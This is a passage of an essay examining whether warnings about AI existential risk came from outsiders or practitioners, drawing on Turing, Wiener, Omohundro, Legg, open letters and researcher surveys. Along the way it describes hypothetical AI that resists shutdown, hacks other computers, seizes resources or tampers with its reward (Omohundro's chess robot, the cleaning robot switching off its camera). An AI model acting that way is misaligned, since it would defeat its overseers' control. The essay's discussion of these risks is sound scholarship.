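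Even Stuart Russell's warning began with a film. He told Ford that National Public Radio had called to interview him about *Transcendence*, which he had not seen, so he went to watch it. Johnny Depp played an AI professor, apparently in Russell's own department at Berkeley. Russell then wrote an article with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek that he described as "at least superficially, a review of the movie". A researcher who saw only Hawking's name and a film title in the headline could reasonably have stopped reading.

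None of this is evidence about the risk, because a claim is no less likely to be true when a newspaper illustrates it with a Terminator. Practitioners had somewhat better grounds for distrusting extravagant claims about AI in general. In an interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun blamed past "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, on people who had claimed things they could not deliver.

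The press was also careless about who counted as a practitioner. Sherman set five people against Gates, Hawking and Musk, but one was an economist and another an applied ethicist. He quoted these two on jobs and on responsibility for autonomous drones, and neither quotation mentioned superintelligence.

### Russell's explanation

Russell did not think practitioners had been persuaded by good reasons. He told Ford that he had collected between 25 and 30 arguments for ignoring the problem, and that none of them made sense. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an essay adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, gives some examples, including the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell wondered why well-informed people would say such things.

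He suggested two slightly different explanations. In the interview with Ford, he described a "knee-jerk defensive reaction", in which an individual researcher feels threatened by the thought that AI is dangerous and looks for a reason to keep it out of mind. In the essay, he suspected "tribalism", an instinct among AI researchers to "circle the wagons" when they think someone is attacking their field.

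Russell's best evidence for tribalism was a report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, which stated that superhuman robots were probably not possible. According to Russell, the report gave no argument for this claim, and he compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. AI researchers had spent sixty years arguing with philosophers who told them that AI would never succeed, and some researchers were now saying the same, just when outsiders had started to worry that it would.

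That reversal is odd enough to make a motive plausible. But Russell was guessing, and said so. Bad arguments do not show that someone has a hidden motive, since people often defend sensible views badly, especially when a journalist phones them. Russell also picked out some of the worst arguments he had heard. Bengio's points about slow, specialised learning were much better than the one about calculators. Bengio had also agreed with Knight that people should discuss the eventual consequences of AI, although misuse worried him more than machines taking over.

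Explaining the sceptics' views as tribalism also focuses on who is speaking, much as the non-practitioner argument does. In the same essay, Russell calls the claim that Musk and Hawking were worried out of ignorance a "classic ad hominem argument". His own case rests on his answers to the sceptics' arguments, and his speculation about their motives gives readers who find those answers unconvincing no reason to change their minds.

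### Bengio's later account

Bengio is a useful witness because, after changing his mind in 2023, he tried to explain why he had dismissed the warnings. His August 2023 essay partly supports both explanations.

Part of Bengio's explanation matches what he had said at the time. He wrote that human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away" and that the systems in his laboratory were "so incompetent relative to humans" that it was hard to feel threatened. He and others also assumed that human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. These were reasons for his view, whether or not they were good enough. His view also changed after he used a system that failed much less often, as one would expect if the earlier failures had been a reason for it.

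The rest of Bengio's explanation is closer to Russell's. Bengio had read *Human Compatible* before publication and understood its argument, but he still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He wrote that most people want to think of themselves as good, that it is painful to think one's work might be greatly destructive, and that people find comfort in reassuring arguments. In Time's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to being told that you had been building a bomb.

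Bengio's account fits the defensive reaction that Russell described to Ford much better than it fits tribalism. He describes protecting his own opinion of his work, which he could have done even if no outsider had criticised the field. He does not mention siding with his colleagues against critics or resenting attacks on AI.

There are reasons to be cautious about his account. It covers one person, looking back after several years, when he was trying to persuade colleagues who still held his old view. Saying that the old view came partly from discomfort suited that purpose. He admitted that biases were probably still affecting his thinking. His account also cannot show what LeCun or Ng was thinking.

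Bengio also gave a simpler explanation, that he had barely considered the question. He told Obsolete that he first came across the idea around 2013 and that in machine learning it "was not a subject". One of his master's students, David Krueger, was very concerned about it, but Bengio did not pay him much attention. Krueger was more hopeful at the time. He wrote in a comment under *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum post about the 2016 interview, that he had talked to Bengio about the issue several times and that Bengio "has moved". Both accounts could be right, because Bengio may have become happier for others to study the risk without studying it himself. He told Ford in 2018 that it was "fine that some people study the question".

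Bengio came to think that people had to read about the risk before they could see why it was a problem. He told Obsolete that if someone had asked him five or ten years earlier whether machines smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have replied that "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". He guessed, joking, that about 0.1% of the machine learning community used to pay attention to the question. If the true figure was close to that, most of the practitioners whose calm reassured journalists between 2014 and 2017 had never examined the risk.

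## Whether the warnings came only from outsiders

The outsider premise is the easiest of the three to check, because people gave the warnings publicly, under their own names. Deciding who counts as a practitioner is harder.

### Who counts as a practitioner

At least four tests could decide whether someone is a practitioner: formal training in AI, published technical research, work experience, or a current job building systems. People who used the non-practitioner argument rarely said which they meant, and Calo switched from training to work experience between his draft and the printed essay.

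For most people, the choice of test makes no difference. Hawking, for example, fails all four tests, and LeCun passes all four. The choice matters for some of the six people below, and several of these entries are debatable.

| Person | Formal training in AI | Published technical research on AI | Work experience in AI | Building AI systems, 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Some | No, philosophy | No | No |
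| Elon Musk | No | No | As founder and investor | Only through employees |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | University research, not products |
| Shane Legg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No | Theory only | At a non-profit he co-founded | No |
| Rodney Brooks | Yes | Yes, mostly robotics | Yes | Yes, robots |

Musk is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider because he funded so much AI research. He had put money into DeepMind and Vicarious before he helped found OpenAI, and Tesla's driver-assistance software used neural networks. An investor can ask researchers what they expect to build next, so Musk probably knew more than most outsiders. But he did not do the research himself. Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, did not think that experience made him an AI researcher.

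Musk, a frequent target of the non-practitioner argument, also used it against a sceptic. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". Neither man had published AI research. Zuckerberg had studied some computer science and had spent part of 2016 programming an AI assistant for his house, so he did slightly better than Musk on two of the four tests.

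Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is self-taught and has no degree. He and his colleagues wrote mathematical papers on questions such as how a program could trust a modified version of itself. Practitioners disagreed about how to classify this work. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed MIRI under the "futurist community" and described its work as more philosophical than their own. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, cited several MIRI papers alongside ordinary computer science. Yudkowsky was not building systems, and I think it is fair to call him an outsider to machine learning, though not to AI theory.

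Brooks had strong credentials in AI, including years as director of MIT's AI laboratory, but he specialised in robots whose behaviour engineers had largely designed by hand. When he wrote in 2014 about what deep learning could and could not do, he was judging a neighbouring field. It would be harsh to call him an outsider for that, but no harsher than calling Russell one because he did not ship products.

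Russell is excluded only if building AI means making commercial products, which is roughly what Ng meant by "those of us shipping AI technology" and Brooks by "product level". That definition would also exclude Bengio and Michael Littman, university professors whom journalists quoted as unworried experts. Legg meets even this definition. He wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence at a Swiss AI institute and then co-founded DeepMind, which by 2014 was training networks to play video games. A definition that excluded him would also exclude almost everyone Sofge and Naam relied on.

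### Turing, Wiener and Good

The warnings are older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from the mid-1950s. Alan Turing gave two of them on BBC radio in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), delivered on a discussion programme recorded in Manchester, he argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

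The other talk was *Can Digital Computers Think?* *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes its best-known passage, in which Turing suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing was talking about lost control and lost pride, not extinction. He thought the danger was remote, though he expected it within a thousand years if it came at all. It is hard to think of anyone in 1951 with a better claim to be a practitioner than Turing, who had designed a computer and written a chess program. He had to work through the program by hand because no existing machine could run it.

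Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), gave a more detailed warning than Turing's. He began with programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that such machines could go beyond some of their designers' limitations and so become "both effective and dangerous".

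Wiener argued that machines work so much faster than people that we may understand what a machine is doing only when it is too late to intervene, and that a machine pursues exactly the goal its designers gave it. In one of his examples, a factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. He wrote that people therefore had to make certain that the purpose they gave a machine was "the purpose which we really desire". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a core claim very close to this 54 years later, though Wiener's argument did not require machines to be smarter than people. He thought that there would "for a long time at least"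 be some level at which the brain was better.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had built the best-known checkers program, disagreed in a reply in Science that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had opened his article by attributing that last claim, in almost the same words, to the man in the street and rejecting it. Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

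The pattern of 2015 already existed in 1960, when a famous theorist gave the warning and a builder dismissed it. Newspapers sensationalized the danger then too, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". Wiener was more measured when U.S. News & World Report asked him, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might get the upper hand. He said the danger was real if people were not realistic about it, and that it came essentially from "intellectual laziness".

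Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's main point. Wiener's bottle factory has no will and does what its owner told it to do. If the instructions are wrong, the machine is not safe just because all its intentions derive from them. Samuel knew far more than Wiener about how the checkers program worked, but they disagreed mostly about whether people can state what they want, and writing a checkers program does not settle that.

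Samuel had some grounds for doubting Wiener's technical judgement, although the mistake he identified was that Wiener had underestimated computers. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) pointed out that Wiener had thought in a 1952 paper that storing and processing information was beyond computers, when this had become their main use. Samuel also wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified.

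I. J. Good's 1965 paper is the source of the idea of an intelligence explosion. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records that Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published it. He was a statistician with long experience of computers but did not build AI programs, so he is another borderline practitioner. In 1965 he was mostly an enthusiast, and his opening sentence claims that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He included the warning as a condition, writing that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Late in life, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

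### Computer scientists from Minsky to Russell

Marvin Minsky co-founded MIT's AI laboratory and was a central figure in the field. People often count him among those who gave early warnings because of a thought experiment in which a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The usual source is Russell's textbook, which reports only that Minsky once suggested it. Minsky did warn in his own words, in his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, that it is dangerous to hand over our wishes to a machine without understanding how it will carry them out. But in a 1994 essay for Scientific American, he wrote that robots would inherit the Earth and that they would be our children. He does not seem to have been very worried about machines replacing people.

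Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is a much clearer case. Omohundro had been a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois and had worked on machine vision and a parallel programming language. Six years before *Superintelligence*, his paper set out what Bostrom later called the instrumental convergence thesis, and Bostrom drew on it. His example was a chess-playing robot that, if designed carelessly, would resist being switched off and try to break into other computers just to play better chess. Readers who discounted the thesis because it came from a philosopher were therefore discounting an argument that a computer scientist had already published.

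Legg finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in the same year. Most of it is a mathematical treatment of how to define and measure intelligence in general. In the conclusion, Legg wrote that if anything ever approached absolute power, "a superintelligent machine would come close", and that careful preparation might "avert disaster" and also bring an age of prosperity. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. By then he was running DeepMind with his co-founders. I know of no clearer counterexample from before 2014 to the premise that the warnings came only from outsiders.

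The field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also took up the question in 2008 and 2009, when it convened a panel on long-term AI futures under the AI researchers Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. According to the passage that Russell and colleagues quote, one subgroup reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Its members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and on what "intelligence explosion" should mean.

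The panel is evidence both for and against the argument. Senior practitioners were discussing the problem five years before Hawking's article, so nobody can claim that outsiders introduced them to it, but most of those present were unconvinced. One exception was David McAllester, an expert on machine learning and automated reasoning who chaired the group on long-term control. According to Slate Star Codex, he told a newspaper that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

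Russell began to speak publicly in 2014, first in the article with Hawking and then under his own name. In a contribution to Edge that November, he wrote that machines with misaligned values could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems" if they became more capable than people. On his website he compared AI with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as a central part of their own field, not a matter for outside critics. He also reported that senior colleagues who had never expressed concern in public were privately starting to take the issue seriously. This is hearsay from someone who was trying to recruit them, but it suggests that a count of public warnings may understate concern among researchers.

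### Scott Alexander's list

Alexander's May 2015 reply to Sofge, Ng's interviewer and Naam was mainly a list of names. Each person on it had to be involved in AI and machine learning, and had to be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist with a good record at a large company. They also had to have spoken out firmly, more than once, about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity here means the point at which machines surpass people and progress becomes very fast.

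Ten living researchers met the criteria, and Alexander added Turing and Good. The ten included Russell, McAllester, Omohundro, Legg, Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error with rewards), and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. The list is a very strong answer to the claim that real experts do not take superintelligence seriously.

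Because of the "and/or", a researcher could qualify by expecting superintelligence soon, without thinking it was dangerous. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050, and he welcomed robots as our evolutionary heirs. Sutton told a conference that future AIs "will not be under our control" and that ordinary humans would inevitably become less important. He wanted social and legal arrangements to make this go well, and did not propose to prevent it. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University described a society of competing artificial minds in a fairly detached way. Schmidhuber called Russell's concerns "reasonable" but mostly discussed a type of self-improving program that he had invented.

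By my count, five of the ten clearly presented advanced AI as a grave danger in the passages Alexander quoted: Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. A sixth, the computer vision researcher Andrew Davison, said only that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp". Five is enough to refute the claim that the warnings came only from outsiders, but it is much weaker evidence of widespread alarm than ten would be.

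Some of the quotations are also weaker than they look, though this doesn't change who belongs on the list. Alexander took the views of Moravec and Shanahan from the Amazon descriptions of their books. He ends his quotation from Good just before the clause about docility, the only part that makes it a warning. He also attributes Turing's line about machines taking control to the wrong one of the two talks.

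A commenter on the post objected that people who expect superintelligence may be more likely to go into AI. He compared them to astrophysicists, many of whom believe in microbes on Mars, perhaps because people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that someone could distrust worried AI researchers because they were biased, or worried non-researchers because they were ignorant, but that anyone who did both had "ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter answered that both groups might really be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but it is a much more pessimistic position than the non-practitioner argument, which depends on the researchers' opinions being worth something.

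Alexander thought that sceptics and worriers mostly agreed that human-level AI was not close, that nobody should ban AI research, and that a few good people should start on the problem. He quoted LeCun, who considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant but added that "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) similarly concluded that researchers "agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". This view is partly right but somewhat understates the disagreement. Alexander himself admitted to serious differences over how soon to act, and over whether AI might improve so quickly that there would be no time to prepare once the danger was visible.

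### The open letter of January 2015

Alexander could have pointed to a much longer list of names. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark, was one of the four institutes in the Hawking article. On 11 January 2015 it announced an open letter on AI research. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then. By the time AI Magazine, the AAAI's publication, printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people from all professions had signed.

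The magazine listed just over a hundred of the earliest signers in order. Russell is first, followed by the presidents of the AAAI and of the main international AI conference. Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Norvig of Google, and the founders of DeepMind are in the first fifteen. Musk is 37th and Hawking is 46th.

Several of the sceptics are there too:

- Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, who were all four of Sofge's sources for his January article
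- Oren Etzioni, whom Naam quoted in May
- Eric Horvitz, whom VentureBeat contrasted with Gates
- Ryan Calo, the law professor

George and Calo signed the letter and also gave feedback on the research document that accompanied it, for which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thank them. Ng, Brooks and Littman are not among the printed names, but those are only some of the thousands on the full list.

This is a particular problem for Sofge because both founders of Vicarious had signed the letter by 11 January, more than two weeks before he reported that the company was doing nothing to guard against superintelligence. If he was unaware of the letter, lack of coverage was not the reason, since *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists Popular Science among the outlets that reported it.

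But the signatures do not show that LeCun or Etzioni was secretly worried. The letter is mild. Its signers recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not use the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "existential". Someone who cared only about self-driving cars and biased software, or who thought Musk's warnings were nonsense, could have signed it.

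Russell and his co-authors went further in the attached document. Its second half covered long-term research, including how to design a system that does not resist being switched off and whether machines might improve themselves rapidly. They argued that few researchers would confidently call the probability of superintelligence negligible, and that a non-negligible probability justified a modest investment, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They did not claim that superintelligence was likely. The letter referred to the document for examples, so people who signed the letter endorsed research of this kind, though how many of them read the document is unknown.

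The letter is good evidence that leading practitioners considered safety research respectable, but not that they feared extinction. The research document includes a complaint that people had called its agenda "anti-AI", which seems an odd label given that the heads of so many AI laboratories signed.

### "Concrete Problems" and the Asilomar Principles

In June 2016 six researchers, all of them AI practitioners, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

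"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of problem. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had instructed it to avoid vases. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It might need more supervision than people have time to give. While learning, it might try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also carry habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. For each problem, the paper suggested experiments that researchers could run on existing systems.

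"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately avoids warning about extinction. It says that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. Amodei and his colleagues did not dismiss the larger danger, though a sceptic could quote this passage as a rebuke to Bostrom. They found the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" and thought it prudent to develop methods that would still work as systems became more powerful.

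Outsiders had already raised some of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its example of a robot that switches off its camera is a version of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward, and the paper acknowledges that MIRI had studied this. It also cites Stuart Armstrong on limiting a machine's impact. Legg, Norvig and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI gave detailed feedback on the paper. Christiano's work on it also had support from a Future of Life Institute grant programme, which Musk's $10 million pledge largely funded. By 2016, an outsider's money was paying for practitioners to turn philosophers' worries into experiments, which makes it rather difficult to sort the field into insiders and outsiders.

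In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants produced a set of principles that mentioned the extreme scenarios. The 146 attendees included Russell, Bengio, Bostrom and Musk. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, a principle went into the final list only if 90% of those considering it agreed. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles, most of which concern matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and cooperation between developers.

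The last five principles are about the longer term. One is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Another is to place "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves rapidly. A third is to plan for the dangers of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with effort "commensurate with their expected impact". *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for the year, put the number of AI researchers who had signed the principles at 1,273. Tegmark wrote in the report that the new principles "had real teeth", whereas the 2015 letter had been worded only "in vague terms".

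I think he was half right. More than a thousand AI researchers had signed a text that treats existential risk from AI as a legitimate subject for planning. That is hard to reconcile with JASON's claim, in a report published the same month as the conference, that such threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most people in computer science. But the phrase "commensurate with their expected impact" leaves the size of the risk open. A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion could sign and then do very little. Compared with the 2015 letter, the principles show that many more practitioners were willing to discuss the subject by name, but not how many thought a catastrophe was likely.

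### Mostly outsiders

Not all warnings about AI risk came from outsiders. Among AI practitioners, Legg and Omohundro gave serious warnings in 2008, and Russell did so from 2014. Turing had warned of the risk before the field had a name. None of these warnings was obscure by July 2017, when Brooks said that the people giving warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves".

Brooks could retreat to a weaker version of the argument, that the best-known warnings came from outsiders and few practitioners agreed with them. Calo's "almost exclusively" already comes close to this.

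The best-known people warning about AI risk did come from outside the field, but this partly reflects how the press covered the warnings. When thousands of people signed the 2015 open letter, ITPro's headline was *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, and the line below it named Musk. The article mentions DeepMind's three co-founders further down, without naming them. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* also begins with Hawking and Musk. Two years later, Gizmodo Australia reported that 880 robotics and AI researchers had endorsed the Asilomar Principles, and named four notable supporters: Hawking, Musk, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Only Kurzweil had a career in AI, which the article did not mention.

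AI researchers signed the letter first and in much greater numbers than the celebrities, although press coverage gave the impression that physicists and entrepreneurs were behind the warnings. Journalists understandably focused on the celebrities, because far more people had heard of Hawking than of Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president. The outsiders' fame is therefore very weak evidence of who else agreed with them.

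Ideas about AI risk went back and forth between practitioners and outsiders for decades. A defender of the weaker version might argue that the worried practitioners got the idea from outsiders, and there is some support for this. Omohundro credits Yudkowsky with calling for "friendly AI", and Amodei and his colleagues cite Bostrom. But Bostrom took the intelligence explosion from Good and much of instrumental convergence from Omohundro, and Wiener had described the problem of badly chosen goals before Bostrom was born.

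The second half, that worried practitioners were few, is more plausible. The AAAI panel was sceptical overall, only about half of Alexander's ten were clearly alarmed, and the documents with the most signatures required the least agreement from signers. Finding out how many researchers were worried would take surveys, because nobody compiled these lists of names as samples. But if the claim is now that most practitioners were unworried, it is the consensus premise rather than the outsider premise, and the professions of Musk and Hawking are no longer relevant.

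## What surveys show about AI researchers' views

In surveys of AI researchers, many people answer the same questions, including researchers whom journalists have not contacted. Several groups have run such surveys, and the earliest predate the 2014 argument that AI risk warnings came from people who did not build AI.

The surveys cover three questions that people often merge: when AI will match or surpass humans, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how much priority the danger deserves. Someone who expects superintelligence only in the next century might still think it would probably be a disaster. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of more research on the risk wrote that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted the research to start early because they thought it would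 take several decades.

### The survey behind Bostrom's book

The expert forecasts in *Superintelligence* match the results of a survey that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They emailed four groups and asked when there would be machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

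| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

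Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, adding 13% for "on balance bad" to the 18% for extremely bad. This figure is a poor guide to what practitioners thought, because 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended a philosophy conference or AGI conferences that Müller or both authors organised. Most people at the philosophy conference did no technical work. Most of those at the AGI conferences did, but they had chosen to attend meetings about general AI, one of which was about its impacts and risks.

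The most-cited authors matter most to the consensus premise. Only 29 of them answered, and on average they put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8% and the chance of an outcome that was bad on balance at 13%. The invitation had told them that the survey would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". In a group this small, three very pessimistic people could account for more than half of the 8% average.

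People who thought the questions were silly may also have been the least likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the first conference, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 17 of the most-cited authors who had not replied. Two then answered, and both expected human-level AI earlier than the group's average. Two people are too few to show much, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their predicted dates, so the check doesn't show whether the other non-respondents thought AI was dangerous.

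Müller and Bostrom also cite a poll from around 1972, in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie published very little about his method, but the poll suggests that practitioners have never been unanimous about this risk.

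### Etzioni's question and the reply

Oren Etzioni, one of the unworried practitioners Naam had quoted, objected to Bostrom's reliance on surveys like this one and ran his own. In March 2016 the AAAI emailed it to 193 of its Fellows on his behalf. The Fellows are a very senior group, chosen for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to the Fellows and asked them one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

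Oren Etzioni published the results of his survey of AAAI Fellows in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added together the answers "more than 25 years" and "never" and, according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, concluded that 92% of the Fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. In the comments he printed, one Fellow expected it to take "way, way, way more than 25 years", and another called Nick Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and the "Donald Trump" of AI.

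Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell, who had taken Etzioni's survey, replied in the same magazine. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked only for a date, not about a threat to humanity, and had inferred views on risk by treating anything more than 25 years away as too distant to be a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as an expert who saw no danger. Bostrom would have been counted as unworried too, since he thought the dates in his own surveys were, if anything, too early.

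Dafoe and Russell added that the same reasoning would justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also pointed out that 75% of the Fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, so Etzioni's headline could equally have said that most experts thought it was inevitable.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell were right that Etzioni's data could not support his headline, but they were less careful with their own evidence. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They did not mention that only 29 people had replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. The 15% also covers both existential catastrophe and outcomes that are merely bad on balance.

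Their claim that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's is also somewhat overstated. A quarter of the Fellows answered "never" when asked about superintelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% said that human-level machine intelligence would never have a 50% chance of existing, and 16.5% said the same of a 90% chance. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than the ability to do most jobs, which probably explains some of the gap, but the Fellows may also have been more sceptical.

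Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly but did not address the main objection. He did not explain why superintelligence would be safe if it arrived late. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an earlier apology by email. He agreed that people should avoid ad hominem attacks, that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that his article had offered "unique data" and that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

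*The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) quotes an interview in which Etzioni conceded that malevolent AI is reasonable to think about on a timescale of 50 or 100 years or more. If that was his view, he and Russell disagreed mostly about urgency. Etzioni's survey was decent evidence on urgency, since none of 80 senior researchers expected superintelligence within ten years.

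### The surveys of conference authors

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led them since 2016, and Dafoe worked on the first. She put all three questions, about timing, likelihood and priority, to people who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences. They count as practitioners by almost any standard, unless the standard is having shipped products.

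In the 2016 survey, 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the next two rounds. In 2022, 738 people replied, a response rate of 17%. In 2023, the survey expanded from two conferences to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Each person saw only some of the questions.

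Grace used a more demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence than Müller and Bostrom did: machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecasts, this had a 50% chance of being feasible by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. Grace asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their date in 2023 was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The gap of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

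AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) used Müller and Bostrom's question about the likelihood of different long-run effects, but gave "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome. The median researcher put the chance of such an outcome at 5%. The median was still 5% in 2022 and 2023, though the mean fell from 14% to 9% between those years. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance at 5% or higher, and 38% put it at 10% or higher.

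An "extremely bad" outcome need not be extinction, so in the later rounds Grace and her colleagues also asked more specific questions. In 2023 they asked each respondent one of the three questions below, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
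| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

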